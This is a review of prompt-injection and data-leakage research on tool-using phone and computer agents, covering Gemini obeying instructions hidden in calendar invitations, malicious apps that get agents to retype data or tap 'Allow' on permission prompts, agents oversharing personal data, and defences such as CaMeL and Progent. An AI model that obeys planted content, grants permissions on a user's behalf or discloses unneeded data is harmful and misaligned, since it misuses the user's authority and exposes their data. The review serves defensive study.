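In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, in which untrusted content leads an agent to misuse the user's authority. Like Ahn and Lee, they argue that a system has to check both the agent's authority and where the content behind an action came from. The phone in the calendar example checks only the agent's authority.

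### Why permission lists no longer settle the question

The stranger gets the calendar entry in the same way that an app in Felt and colleagues' example gets a text message sent without having the permission to send it. In both cases, the final check is on the deputy, which has the necessary access.

When one app calls another, however, Android knows which app is calling and can look up its permissions. The stranger is not an app, so there are no permissions to compare with the agent's. Treating the messaging app as the caller would not help, because that app may have access to the contacts and the internet that the user never meant to give the stranger. The stranger also doesn't have to get a malicious app onto the phone, which most of the earlier attacks required.

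Felt and colleagues could look for vulnerable apps by searching their code for a path from an open component to a protected function. An agent always has such a path, because its purpose is to act in other apps. The risk depends on how often the model follows a stranger's request, which can vary with the model, the wording and chance. A developer can fix an app by closing the faulty path in its code. Testing an agent gives less assurance, because an attack that rarely succeeds with one wording may succeed more often with another.

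The request may also pass through several services before anything happens on the phone. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the user, the company that runs the agent, the main agent, any helper agents and the tools they call. Each may have its own credentials. Android may detect only the last call, so comparing the permissions of two apps would leave out most of the chain.

### Calendar invitations that controlled Gemini

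Nassi and colleagues tested Gemini in early 2025 as a web app, a phone app and part of Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. Their attacker needed to know only the victim's email address. The researchers put instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, for example, Gemini read the attacker's invitation along with the real ones.

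Some of the effects were limited to the conversation, such as insults and advertising. In other tests, Gemini deleted a calendar event, opened an apartment's windows or switched on its boiler.

Another group of attacks made Gemini open other apps. These attacks worked only on Android, because they depended on the operating system letting the assistant launch apps. Gemini started Zoom, which streamed video of the user to the researchers' meeting. It also opened web pages that could estimate the phone's location from its internet address. In one test, it passed the titles of six meetings to an outside website.

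The video attack involved two deputies, Gemini and Zoom. The sender of the message could not use the camera, but Gemini could open Zoom, and Zoom could use the camera. Each app did something it had permission to do, so no Android permission check failed.

Google had already tried to keep Gemini's parts separate. The part that read the calendar could not start the part that controlled the home. This did not contain the request, because the calendar part returned its results, including the stranger's words, to a coordinating model that could start either.

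Nassi and colleagues rated 10 of their 14 scenarios as high risk or worse. They give the share as 73%, apparently because they counted two versions of the video attack separately. The ratings combine the possible harm with how easy the attack is to carry out, and do not measure how often it succeeds. One of the 14 scenarios comes from an earlier blog post, and another is a self-spreading email that the researchers describe only as something attackers could build.

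The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. According to the statement Google supplied for the paper, it responded by:

- asking users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, including those that cross between apps or control devices
- improving how Gemini detects and removes suspicious links
- adding a classifier, a model that tries to filter out malicious instructions.

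Google called the scenarios theoretical, although the researchers had carried out most of them on the live service. Google reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that its defences held. No outside team appears to have published a repeat of the tests. Nassi and colleagues estimated that a set of defences they had proposed themselves would reduce every risk to medium or lower. The tests came before Gemini could operate apps through Computer Control, so they did not measure how well it resists hostile text on an app's screen.

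### How often agents follow hostile content

Nassi and colleagues reported which attacks worked, but not how many attempts each took. Wu and colleagues repeated most of their attacks ten times in their 2025 tests, which covered hijacked links and other weaknesses. They tried 11 kinds of attack on nine agents, and an average of 6.3 kinds worked on each agent. Seven or eight kinds worked on each of the five research frameworks, and four to seven worked on each of the four commercial agents.

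The average combines very different problems, including private data in logs and invisible windows that intercept the agent's taps. Misleading text on the screen is the closest to the stranger's message. It worked in 2 to 10 of 10 attempts, depending on the research framework. All five frameworks used GPT-4o, so the software around a model can make a large difference.

The researchers also gave the agents harmful instructions directly. The frameworks carried out between 5 and 9 of the 10 instructions, and the commercial agents carried out none. In the detailed results, the invisible window and pop-up attacks each worked on seven of the nine agents. The paper's introduction exaggerates this, stating that every agent failed against them.

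*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested cases much closer to the calendar example. It gave agents 142 tasks on emulated Android phones with 13 real apps. The user's request was always harmless, but the agent came across hostile instructions in an email, web page, social media post, saved file or tool's reply. Afterwards, software checked the state of the phone, for example whether a private message had gone to the attacker. A language model judged the unclear cases, and it agreed with human reviewers on 92% of the 76 cases they checked.

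| Model | Never reached the hostile content | Followed it, at least partly | Resisted it and finished the task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 87 | 39 | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18 | 64 | 58 | 51.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24 | 58 | 51 | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 57 | 53 | 47.5% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 36 | 47 | 54 | 44.3% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 53 | 36 | 42 | 40.4% |

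In the few remaining runs, the agent resisted the attack but did not finish the task.

The success rate excludes runs in which the agent never reached the hostile content, because counting them would make an agent that got lost look safe. It includes attacks the agent only partly carried out. Counting only complete attacks gives success rates of 33% to 58%.

Instructions in tool replies were the least effective against all six models. AppFunctions also returns data from a function, so instructions in that data may also be less effective, but Chen and colleagues did not test it. Emails and text messages worked well against all four general-purpose models, the first four in the table.

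The researchers suggest that stronger agents may be more exposed because they are also better at completing the attacker's task. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at working across apps and also followed hostile content most often. Letting the smaller Gemini 3 Flash reason before acting raised the success rate of attacks against it from 51.2% to 57.9%. With reasoning, it abandoned fewer tasks but partly carried out more of the hostile requests.

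Greater ability does not always have this effect, since the stronger models in Ahn and Lee's tests resisted the attacks better than the small one. The two studies used such different attacks and tasks that neither gives a general rate for mobile agents.

Checking only the phone's final state could also miss a harmful action that the agent later reversed. *MobileInject* (2026), a benchmark with 108 cases on an emulated Android phone, checks after every action whether the agent has achieved the user's goal or the attacker's.

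These benchmarks did not test assistants preinstalled on phones. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* points out that such assistants have direct access to sensors and protected system functions, so an attack on one could do more damage. But it may be harder to carry out, since the commercial agents in the 2025 tests resisted harmful instructions much better than the research frameworks did.

### What an approval leaves out

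Google's fixes for Gemini rely partly on asking the user before a sensitive action, which works only if the user can tell from the question what will happen. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines what approvals leave out, though it covers agents that write software rather than agents on phones.

A coding agent may ask its user to approve a command that installs the components a project needs. In one of the researchers' cases, the approved command also started a script that came with the project, and the script changed a file. The approval record named the command correctly but did not mention changes to files. Zhang and colleagues compare the kinds of effect that the record covers with those that occurred:

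recorded = {run a program}

actual = {run a program, change a file}

missing = actual − recorded = {change a file}

The researchers examined 111 pairs of approvals and executions. In 40, the approval record omitted at least one kind of effect. Considering what such commands generally do reduced this to 17, and also reading the project's files reduced it to 13, all of which were test cases the researchers had built. In 11 runs of real public projects, the record omitted an effect in 10, and the same two steps reduced this to 2 and then 0. Most of the missing information was therefore available before the decision but was not included in the approval record.

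The 40 gaps can't all be counted as security failures, because a user might have been happy with the extra effects. The researchers had evidence for only 8 of the gaps that someone had granted the approval, and they couldn't fully prove the link between the recorded approval and what ran afterwards in any of the 40.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that better rules cannot always make up for missing information. Suppose two projects use the same build command. In one, the command runs a script that works only with local files, and in the other the script downloads something. A company wants to allow the first and stop the second. If its approval system sees only the command, both cases look the same:

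input₁ = input₂, so decision(input₁) = decision(input₂)

The system must therefore get one of the two cases wrong. Deciding at random still cannot guarantee the right answer in both.

Adding predicted effects to the approval reduced the number of missing effects from 10 to 3 across 17 workflows. But the system asked for an additional approval in 17 of 18 cases, and in 9 of them the command's effects were all of kinds already on the basic record. Frequent prompts like these could teach people to approve without reading.

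Approvals on phones could have the same gap. Consent to an Android interaction session seems to cover whole apps, so a user who lets an agent use the messaging and calendar apps would also have allowed the entry that the stranger requested, without being asked about it. An app's function may also do more than its description suggests. No study appears to have measured either problem on phones.

### Data copied into the wrong app

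A malicious app can also use its own screen to ask an agent for data. In the main example from Wu, Peng and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check a refund in a shopping app. The app will not show the refund's status until the agent provides unrelated data, such as a phone number from the user's contacts. The researchers tested three ways the agent could provide this data.

| How the data reached the app | What the app received in the example | Successful trials |
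|---|---|---|
| The agent read the data in one app and typed it into the other | One phone number | 95.1% |
| The agent used a sharing or copying function | A contact card | 93.8% |
| The agent granted the app a permission | Access to the address book | 94.5% |

The tests covered nine third-party agents and five language models on an Android phone, an iPhone and a Huawei phone. Of 14,650 trials, 13,835 succeeded, with similar rates on all three systems. The sandbox and the permission system worked as designed throughout.

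Granting a permission can do the most lasting damage. Phones ask for permission so that a person can decide, but here the agent tapped "Allow". The app could then read the contacts by itself until someone revoked it, and many users don't know which permissions their apps have. Sharing can also give away more than the agent has looked at. In a demonstration with Google Keep, one shared note contained travel dates, a home address and a phone number.

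Gemini 3.7 Flash leaked data least often, in 81.8% of trials, while the other four models did so in 96.5% to 98.9%. Chen and colleagues had found that an older, larger Gemini model was the most vulnerable of the six they tested. The tests were too different to show that Google's models have improved, but they show that a model's rank in one benchmark may not hold in another.

Agents refused or cancelled the request in only 357 trials, or 2.4%. In another 458, they ran out of steps or got stuck, which protected the data by accident.

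The researchers then repeated successful cases with one agent, changing the app so that the agent could finish the task without handing over any data. The attack still worked 52% of the time. Without instructions on the screen, it worked 2% of the time. Pressure to finish a blocked task therefore explains much of the attack's success, but the agent often handed over data unnecessarily.

The 94% comes from tests in which the researchers wrote the malicious apps and used fixed templates for the users' requests, so it doesn't measure the chance that a real malicious app would succeed. Several of the models were smaller, cheaper versions, and none of the agents came preinstalled on a phone. However, the researchers showed that each way of moving data could work with a real source app, using Alipay, Google Keep and Google Contacts.

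Four malware scanners found nothing suspicious in the 83 malicious apps, which contained only ordinary forms, permission requests and sharing functions. Older tools for finding leaks between apps would probably struggle too, because when the agent retypes a phone number from one app into another, neither app sends the other a message that a tool could trace.

### Sharing too much without an attacker

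An agent can disclose data that a task does not need even if nobody has tried to deceive it. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten mock apps for services such as booking a doctor or ordering food. The apps recorded everything an agent typed into a form, even if the agent never submitted it.

The researchers gave the agent a privacy score between 0 and 1 for each task. An agent lost points if it requested personal data it didn't need, gave data to an unnecessary sign-up box or filled in optional personal fields. They counted the tasks that the agent completed with a score of at least 0.7.

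| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks completed with a privacy score of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8% | 47.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 76.0% | 47.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.2% | 45.2% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 57.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.4% | 22.0% |

Depending on the model, 31% to 56% of completed tasks fell below the threshold of 0.7. The researchers chose this value as a practical cut-off, and a different one would change the ranking. The simulated user granted every request for data, so the test did not measure how agents behave after a refusal.

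The most persistent fault was filling in optional fields. For example, an agent might enter a date of birth just because it had the date and the form had a field for it. The agent was allowed to have the data but had poor judgement about when to use it. No attacker had manipulated the agent, so a filter for malicious instructions would not catch this.

Some cases are less clear than a hidden instruction. A food-delivery app may ask for a phone number again in a promotional box unrelated to the order, which its designer hopes people will fill in without thinking. The models did worst at avoiding such boxes in the mock food-delivery app, where they scored 40% on average.

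### Data that stays in context or memory

An agent keeps much of what it reads during a task in its context, the text and images the model uses to choose its next action. Some agents also save information for later tasks. Both the context and the saved information can carry data from one app to another long after the agent read it.

Gemini had just read the meeting titles for the user, so they were in its context when it passed them to an outside website. Nassi and colleagues leaked the subject of an email in a similar way. The blog post they cite had shown that hostile instructions could also get into the information Gemini saves for future conversations, so one message could keep affecting the assistant after the original conversation ended.

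In 2025, Wu and colleagues got the research framework Mobile-Agent-v2 to leak a banking password from its memory by entering it into a screen they controlled. This was a single demonstration, and the researchers had assumed that the agent would have the password in its memory.

Tang and colleagues tested memory in ordinary use with 50 pairs of tasks. The models saved a useful preference during the first task in 50% to 87% of cases and used it correctly in the second task in 20% to 72%. These figures measure the memory's usefulness, not leakage. The researchers list wider leakage between apps among the risks they did not test. No published study appears to have measured how often agents remember something from one app and reveal it in another during a later task.

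### Screenshots sent to a server

Many agents use a model too large to run on a phone, so they send screenshots to a company's servers. The company then receives whatever is on the screen, including notifications and other details unrelated to the task, even if no other app is involved.

In *PriMobiBench*, Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested how much someone with access to these screenshots could learn. They invented 50 people and inserted 2,960 pieces of personal information into screenshots of agents using 16 apps. Models could read up to 82.5% of this information directly, and could reconstruct detailed profiles in about 60% to 70% of cases by combining clues from several screens.

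These results show what a company could learn from the images, but they don't show what any company does with them. The screenshots contained planted information about each person's identity, health, finances and habits, so a real task might reveal much less. Cen and colleagues note that some providers keep data sent to their models for up to 30 days by default to monitor for abuse, and keep some stored conversations longer.

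*CAPED* (2026), a study of ways to protect private information from mobile agents, argues that ordinary task logs do not reliably measure incidental exposure. Its researchers therefore planted private information in 28 tasks, so that they knew what was private and what each task required. No comparable study appears to exist for Gemini or other assistants supplied with phones. Such a study would have to establish what these assistants send during everyday tasks, how much of that they need and how long the companies keep it.

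## Which phone protections carry over to AI agents?

Some phone protections work for AI agents without any changes. Naming a message's recipient, restricting who may call an app and checking its signing certificate all make interception and forgery harder. But they don't stop an authorised agent from doing the wrong thing because of something it read. Researchers have designed defences against this, and the best results so far come from agents on computers. On phones, the evidence is limited to small demonstrations, a simulation and one large test in which no defence prevented more than about half of the leaks.

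### Checks that still work

Naming the recipient, the remedy from 2011, would also stop other apps from receiving the text that some agent frameworks broadcast.

Checking apps against a certificate list like Google's would also keep AI agents from opening fake ones. In *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) got ByteDance's Doubao assistant to open fake versions of WeChat and Gmail. Doubao identified apps by their names, icons and links, which a fake app can copy.

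Restricting callers and checking each request should also carry over, because these protections work the same way whether or not the caller uses a language model. On Christan's Android 17 phone, they protected all 11 components chosen as good examples. An app can rely on such checks when an agent uses AppFunctions, but with screen automation it receives only taps. Zou and colleagues point out that apps cannot tell an agent's taps from those of a person or malware, so they must either weaken their defences or block the agent.

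Android apps can also block screenshots of private screens. In their 2026 tests of malicious apps, Wu and colleagues tried blocking screenshots with nine agents that all used the same model. This reduced successful leaks on Android from 90 of 90 attempts to 40. It stopped all leaks on Huawei's HarmonyOS and none on iOS. Hiding the text descriptions that apps provide for accessibility made no difference on any system. Some agents could get the same information another way, and blocking every way would also stop agents from doing legitimate tasks that need that information.

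Running an app on a separate virtual display may protect less than it seems to. In a test by Zou and colleagues, the Doubao agent was reading Gmail on such a display when a malicious app put a false notice over Gmail. Doubao pressed the notice's button, and the notice never appeared on the user's own screen. The malicious app already had accessibility access and permission to draw over other apps. Android's Computer Control may behave differently.

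None of these checks would stop an agent from adding the stranger's calendar entry. Surapani and colleagues note that knowing which agent made a request does not show that the agent is allowed to take that action for that person.

### If reading a message cost the agent its permissions

IPC Inspection, the 2011 proposal that reduced an app's permissions to those its caller also had, would not help with this problem in its original form. It exempted replies, and when an agent opens the inbox, the messages arrive as a reply to the agent's own request.

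Suppose we removed the exemption and treated each message as a request from its sender. An agent that may read messages, edit the calendar and send texts opens a message from a stranger, who has no permissions on the phone:

{messages, calendar, texts} ∩ {} = {}

The stranger can no longer misuse the agent, but the agent also can't add an appointment, send a reply or even open the next message for the user. Giving known contacts a few permissions would not help much, because a friend shouldn't control the user's calendar either, and a friend's message may include text from someone else.

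IPC Inspection dealt with a similar problem by starting a new copy of the app for each request. An agent could do the same by having a second copy of the model without permissions read the message and report back. But the report may repeat instructions from the stranger's message to the copy that has permissions, much as Gemini's calendar component passed such instructions to its coordinating model. The system therefore also needs rules for how the agent may use the report.

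### Following each value instead

Information-flow control tracks where each piece of data came from and limits what it can influence. Suppose a user asks an agent to add the next club meeting to the calendar, and the date is in the club's newsletter. The user's request determines the action and the title, and the newsletter supplies only the date. The system can check every field of the calendar entry separately:

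Allow(call) = for every field, source(value) ∈ accepted sources(field)

The date field accepts a value from the newsletter because the user asked for that date. The guest list accepts only names from the user, so the newsletter cannot make the agent invite everyone in the user's contacts. The agent keeps its permissions and can continue with other tasks.

This recovers only some of what IPC Inspection would lose. If the newsletter gives the wrong date, the wrong date goes into the calendar. The agent also can't carry out a request such as "do what Alice's email asks" if the rules don't allow an email's contents to determine the agent's actions.

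*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) treats protecting *control flow* and protecting *data flow* as separate problems. Protecting the control flow means untrusted text cannot change which actions a plan contains or the conditions for taking them. Protecting the data flow means the text also cannot corrupt the values the plan uses.

### A planner that never sees the message

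CaMeL, a design from 2025, applies this idea with two language models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task.
2. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted content. It can extract a date or an address but cannot call any tools.
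3. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks the security rules before every tool call.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection, while completing a similar share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the drop in completed tasks as modest. *AgentDojo* (2024) contains 97 user tasks and 70 tools, such as those for managing a calendar or sending messages. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the task needs, such as the contents of a bill the user wants to pay. An agent that ignores the attack still can't pay the bill, so the benchmark can make any good defence tested on it look less useful than it is.

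CaMeL is harder to use with an agent that operates screens, because the planner has to prepare for screens it cannot see. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write a single plan with alternatives, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with 4 in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, their system achieved up to 57% of the performance of leading models that lacked this protection.

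The plan prevented attackers from adding new actions, but attackers could still influence which branch the agent took. A fake cookie notice, for example, could send it to a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues had left out CaMeL's rules about data because those rules are hard to apply to clicks. The same click might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is under the pointer.

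### Revealing only trusted parts of the screen

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, let the planner see part of the screen. Their system, SA-CUA, hides everything at first, then reveals the parts that only the app or website's operator can change, such as menus and buttons. If it fails to recognise a trusted area, the agent loses some information, but no hostile text gets through. An earlier system hid only what it recognised as untrusted, and in their comparison it missed 44.1% of the untrusted free text.

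Sometimes the planner needs a value from a hidden area. Suppose a user wants a software package that prints coloured text, and a forum post suggests one called "termcolor". A component that has not processed the post works out which names would be acceptable, using trusted sources or the planner's own knowledge. SA-CUA reveals "termcolor" to the planner only if it is one of those names. The post therefore can't influence which names are accepted, and the user doesn't have to approve the name.

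In one set of tests with attacks in web pages and desktop apps, no attack succeeded against SA-CUA, and it completed 86.2% of tasks. The system by Foerster and colleagues completed 18.5% using the same model. SA-CUA's user first has to list trusted websites and email contacts, and Seip and colleagues did not consider attackers who take over a listed website or contact.

Moving SA-CUA to a phone would take more than a new version of the software, because it relies on web addresses and the accessibility description of the screen. Ahn and Lee found that Android's description can omit the address of a web page inside an app.

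### Permissions that last for one task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that instead lets the agent read untrusted text but checks every tool call against a list of rules for the current task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent may only search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent mail to Slack, a workplace messaging service, so a language model proposes rules that allow reading the mail and posting the summary.

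Progent then compares the old rules, P, with the proposed ones, P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old rules allow, the new rules take effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so they may forbid more but not allow more. Any expansion needs approval. A program that solves logical formulas makes the comparison, so hostile text cannot talk it into a different answer.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion in these tests to imitate a careless user, so the low rates come mainly from the model writing good rules rather than from the guarantee that permissions cannot grow without approval. When a person reviewed the rules and expansions in AgentDojo, no attacks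 succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile text might cause an update to loosen them. Under Progent's current check, looser rules take effect only if a person or an automatic setting approves them. Progent also does not cover agents that operate screens, or attacks that stay within what the task allows.

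Wu and colleagues adapted Progent's approach to phone agents and tested it against their malicious apps, which required unrelated data before finishing a task. The tests used one agent with five models, for a total of 415 cases per defence. The table shows how often the malicious app still succeeded.

| Defence | All cases | Agent retyped data | Agent shared data | Agent granted a permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
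| None | 94.2% | 94.5% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| Check that each action fits the user's task | 73.5% | 94.5% | 93.3% | 44.1% |
| Task permissions adapted from Progent | 65.8% | 80.0% | 81.5% | 44.1% |
| User tells the agent not to take data from other apps or grant permissions | 50.1% | 76.4% | 73.3% | 14.7% |

The defences worked best when the agent had to grant a permission, which is a distinct step. Typing a phone number into a form looks like an ordinary part of the task, especially when the app says the form is required. The user's instruction worked better than either of the more complicated checks, but it would also forbid legitimate tasks that use two apps. Adding general security principles to the agent's standing instructions had almost no effect.

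### Designs for phones

*Who Grants the Agent Power?* proposes AgentSentry, a system of task permissions for phones. When a user asks an agent to register for an app, AgentSentry uses a prewritten template to create temporary rules that let the agent read emails from the app's domain to find the verification code, but not send any. The researchers demonstrated this once on an Android emulator. The agent completed the registration, and AgentSentry blocked the email's instruction to forward private messages. The demonstration shows that the idea can work, but not how often it would or how many templates everyday use would require.

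Zou and colleagues propose a larger change, a design called Aura. A system agent plans the task, and a separate agent for each app carries it out by calling structured functions instead of using the screen. App developers declare the limits of what their agents may do, and a registry run by phone makers and others approves and signs each declaration. Aura marks everything from websites and other apps as untrusted, and the user has to confirm before any of it goes into a sensitive function, such as a payment.

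On 45 high-risk tasks, Aura acted harmfully in 2 cases, compared with 19 and 18 for two versions of Doubao. It also completed 33 of 35 ordinary tasks, compared with 26 and 27 for Doubao. Both versions of Doubao resisted the attacks in all ten prompt-injection tasks, so the overall improvement is little evidence that Aura handles prompt injection better. The difference came from other tasks, such as leaving an approving comment on a hateful post. Aura also ran on a simulated phone with mock functions, while Doubao had to operate screens, so the results combine the effects of Aura's security, its model and its simpler interface.

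*AOHP*, a modified version of Android, keeps private values away from the agent. For example, the agent receives a placeholder for a card number, and a trusted part of the system fills in the real number if the rules and, where necessary, the user allow it. AOHP passed all five of its security checks, but the researchers had built the payment app for the test and labelled its private fields. If an ordinary app has no labels, as might happen, AOHP has to guess which fields are private.

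| Design | Who sets the limits | What it has to trust | Security result | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | A model writes the plan, and people write the data rules | The planner, interpreter and rules | Stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks | Slightly fewer than without it |
| Progent | A model, with optional fixed rules from people | The rules and whoever approves expansions | 1.0% and 3.9% of attacks succeeded | About as many as without it |
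| AgentSentry | Prewritten templates | The templates and the interpretation of the user's request | Blocked one attack | The one task tested |
| Aura | App developers, the registry and a model | The registry, the phone's secure hardware and the model that reviews actions | 2 of 45 high-risk tasks ended in harm | 33 of 35 |
| SA-CUA | The user lists trusted sources, and a model proposes screen rules | Those sources and the screen rules | No successful attacks | 86.2% in one set of tests |
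| AOHP | App developers label data, and the system guesses the rest | The labels and the part that holds private values | Passed five checks on one app | 75.6% on average, against 54.4% on ordinary Android |

AOHP's higher completion rate was measured in tests without attacks, and the researchers attribute it to interfaces that are easier for agents to use. The other rows come from different tasks and models, so readers can't use the table to rank the designs.

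Other proposals also move control out of the model. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) does not let a model's output or an agent's own report about its security decide whether the agent gets access. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent declare what it needs before it starts and receive no interface for anything else. This design assumes that the declarations and human approvals are trustworthy. *AgentKernel* (2026) acknowledges two weaknesses that could affect many such systems. Hostile text may blur the boundary between trusted and untrusted content, causing content to be labeled incorrectly, and an agent with another way to reach a tool or file can avoid the checks.

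On Android, the function-based designs fit AppFunctions much better than Computer Control. With AppFunctions, a rule can allow "create note" and forbid "send message", but Computer Control simulates taps, which don't come with a description of what they will do.

### What should the user confirm?

Many of these designs ask the user when the system cannot decide, but older research on permissions gives reasons to doubt that this works well. Few people read Android's early permission lists. People were more likely to refuse later prompts if the request surprised them. But an agent may ask for consent at the start of a session, before it has read anything, so if a message later leads it to do something surprising, the user has already agreed.

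Asking for consent to use whole apps also doesn't show users what the agent will do. Suppose a user wants to send Anna a photo from Saturday's hike. The prompt "Allow the assistant to use Gallery and Messages?" does not show which photo the agent chose or who will receive it. If the prompt instead read "Send this photo to Anna in Messages?" and included the photo and Anna's number, the user could notice a mistake. AOHP's designers propose approvals that show where the data comes from, why the agent needs it, where it will go and what will happen. They leave making these approvals understandable without too many interruptions to future work.

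Giving users more detail can mean asking for their approval more often, as it did when Zhang and colleagues added predicted effects to approval requests from coding agents. Aura might also ask often, since its list of sensitive functions includes saving files and sending data over the network, but its tests did not count the confirmations. Seip and colleagues warn that people who see too many security prompts start approving them automatically. No published study appears to have measured whether phone users notice a wrong recipient in an agent's confirmation request.

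A reasonable compromise is for the system to ask the user once for access to the apps and again just before an action that is hard to undo, such as a payment or a message to someone the user did not name. Progent's 6% figure suggests that a system can settle most changes without asking the user, although it comes from agents using a fixed set of tools.

### Why the model should not decide when to ask

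If an agent asks for confirmation only when its model recognises a risk, text that misleads the model about the action may also stop the agent from asking. *MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2026) found that phone agents based on leading models often failed to prevent harm. Instructing the agents to put safety first helped, but the researchers still saw considerable room for improvement.

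Wu and colleagues recommend that a trusted part of the system ask the user for confirmation, and that the agent be unable to answer. In their tests, agents tapped "Allow" on permission prompts. An agent could also tap a confirmation button inside an app on its virtual display, so the question should appear on the user's own screen, outside the agent's control. Android already has a separate system app for consent to Computer Control, and it could perhaps use a similar app for individual actions.

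Fixed rules are good at recognising a named payment function but not at judging context. For example, a user may want to send a photo to Anna but be embarrassed if it went to a work group. *OS-Sentinel* (2026) combines a formal checker that looks for explicit violations with a model that judges the context of a phone agent's actions. The combination improved on earlier methods by 10% to 30% across several measures of detecting unsafe behaviour. In such a system, the model should be able to add a confirmation step but not remove one that the fixed rules require.

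### Who chooses the approved apps?

Google lets Gemini operate only approved apps and says users will be able to turn automation on for individual apps. A short list has security advantages. If Gemini may not operate a newly installed malicious app, that app cannot use its own screen to get other apps' data from Gemini. The phone maker can also test the listed apps and remove any that cause problems. Zou and colleagues accept that keeping Doubao out of banking and messaging apps made attacks harder, although it also made the assistant less useful.

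A list of approved apps does not make the content in those apps safe, since an approved email app still shows messages from strangers. No study appears to have compared attacks on the same agent with and without such a list, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Whoever controls the list can also use it against competitors. If an assistant can order from one food-delivery app but not another, the first app may gain customers for reasons unrelated to security. Google makes its own apps and decides which other companies' apps Gemini may operate. Computer Control is available only to a preinstalled, approved assistant, so a rival assistant needs an agreement with a phone maker before it can compete on equal terms. That requirement also keeps malicious apps from using a powerful interface.

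App makers also have commercial reasons to keep agents out, as the dispute over Doubao suggested. Letting every app refuse agents would protect developers with security concerns, but it would let a dominant app shut out a competing assistant. Aura would not remove this conflict, because its registry would control which agents can take part.

Google could reduce the suspicion of favouritism by publishing the full list, which Siddiqui had to extract from phones, and the reasons for excluding an app. Published criteria would let developers challenge a decision, and Google could still reject unsafe apps.

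### How the protections compare

| Protection | Failure it addresses | Evidence from mobile apps | Evidence from agents | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named recipients | Interception | Android's rules now block several common mistakes | Frameworks that broadcast text leaked it in 20 of 20 trials, and direct input avoided this | The agent may choose the wrong app or data |
| Signing-certificate checks | Fake apps and hijacked links | Sound method, but only 2.2% of apps with web links passed verification in 2017 | Doubao opened fake apps, and Google's list for Gemini includes certificates | A genuine app can show hostile text |
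| Restricted callers and checks on each request | Forged requests and re-delegation | Held in all 11 good examples on an Android 17 phone | No published attack tests of AppFunctions | Someone may have misled an approved agent |
| Blocking screenshots | Exposure of private screens | Not measured in the studies above | Leaks fell from 90 to 40 of 90 on Android, with no change on iOS | Other ways to read the screen, and lost functions |
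| Reducing permissions after each message | Re-delegation | Stopped all the attacks its designers had found, but broke legitimate requests | No direct test | The agent cannot finish most tasks |
| Permissions for one task | Actions unrelated to the request | No direct equivalent, though many people chose temporary location access | 1.0% of attacks succeeded with tools, but 65.8% in a phone adaptation | Leaks that look like part of the task |
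| Information-flow control | Misuse of data and hostile instructions | Worked in a case study of four modified apps | Strong results on computers, and five checks on one phone app | Wrong labels, and tasks that depend on untrusted text |
| User confirmation | Actions the user did not want | People refused about one request in six | Approval records for coding agents often omitted effects | Repeated prompts, and unclear recipients or effects |
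| Approved apps | Malicious or unsuitable apps | Apple's store reviewers approved researchers' test apps | Gemini and Doubao both limit apps, with no comparison of attack rates | Hostile content in approved apps, and power over competitors |
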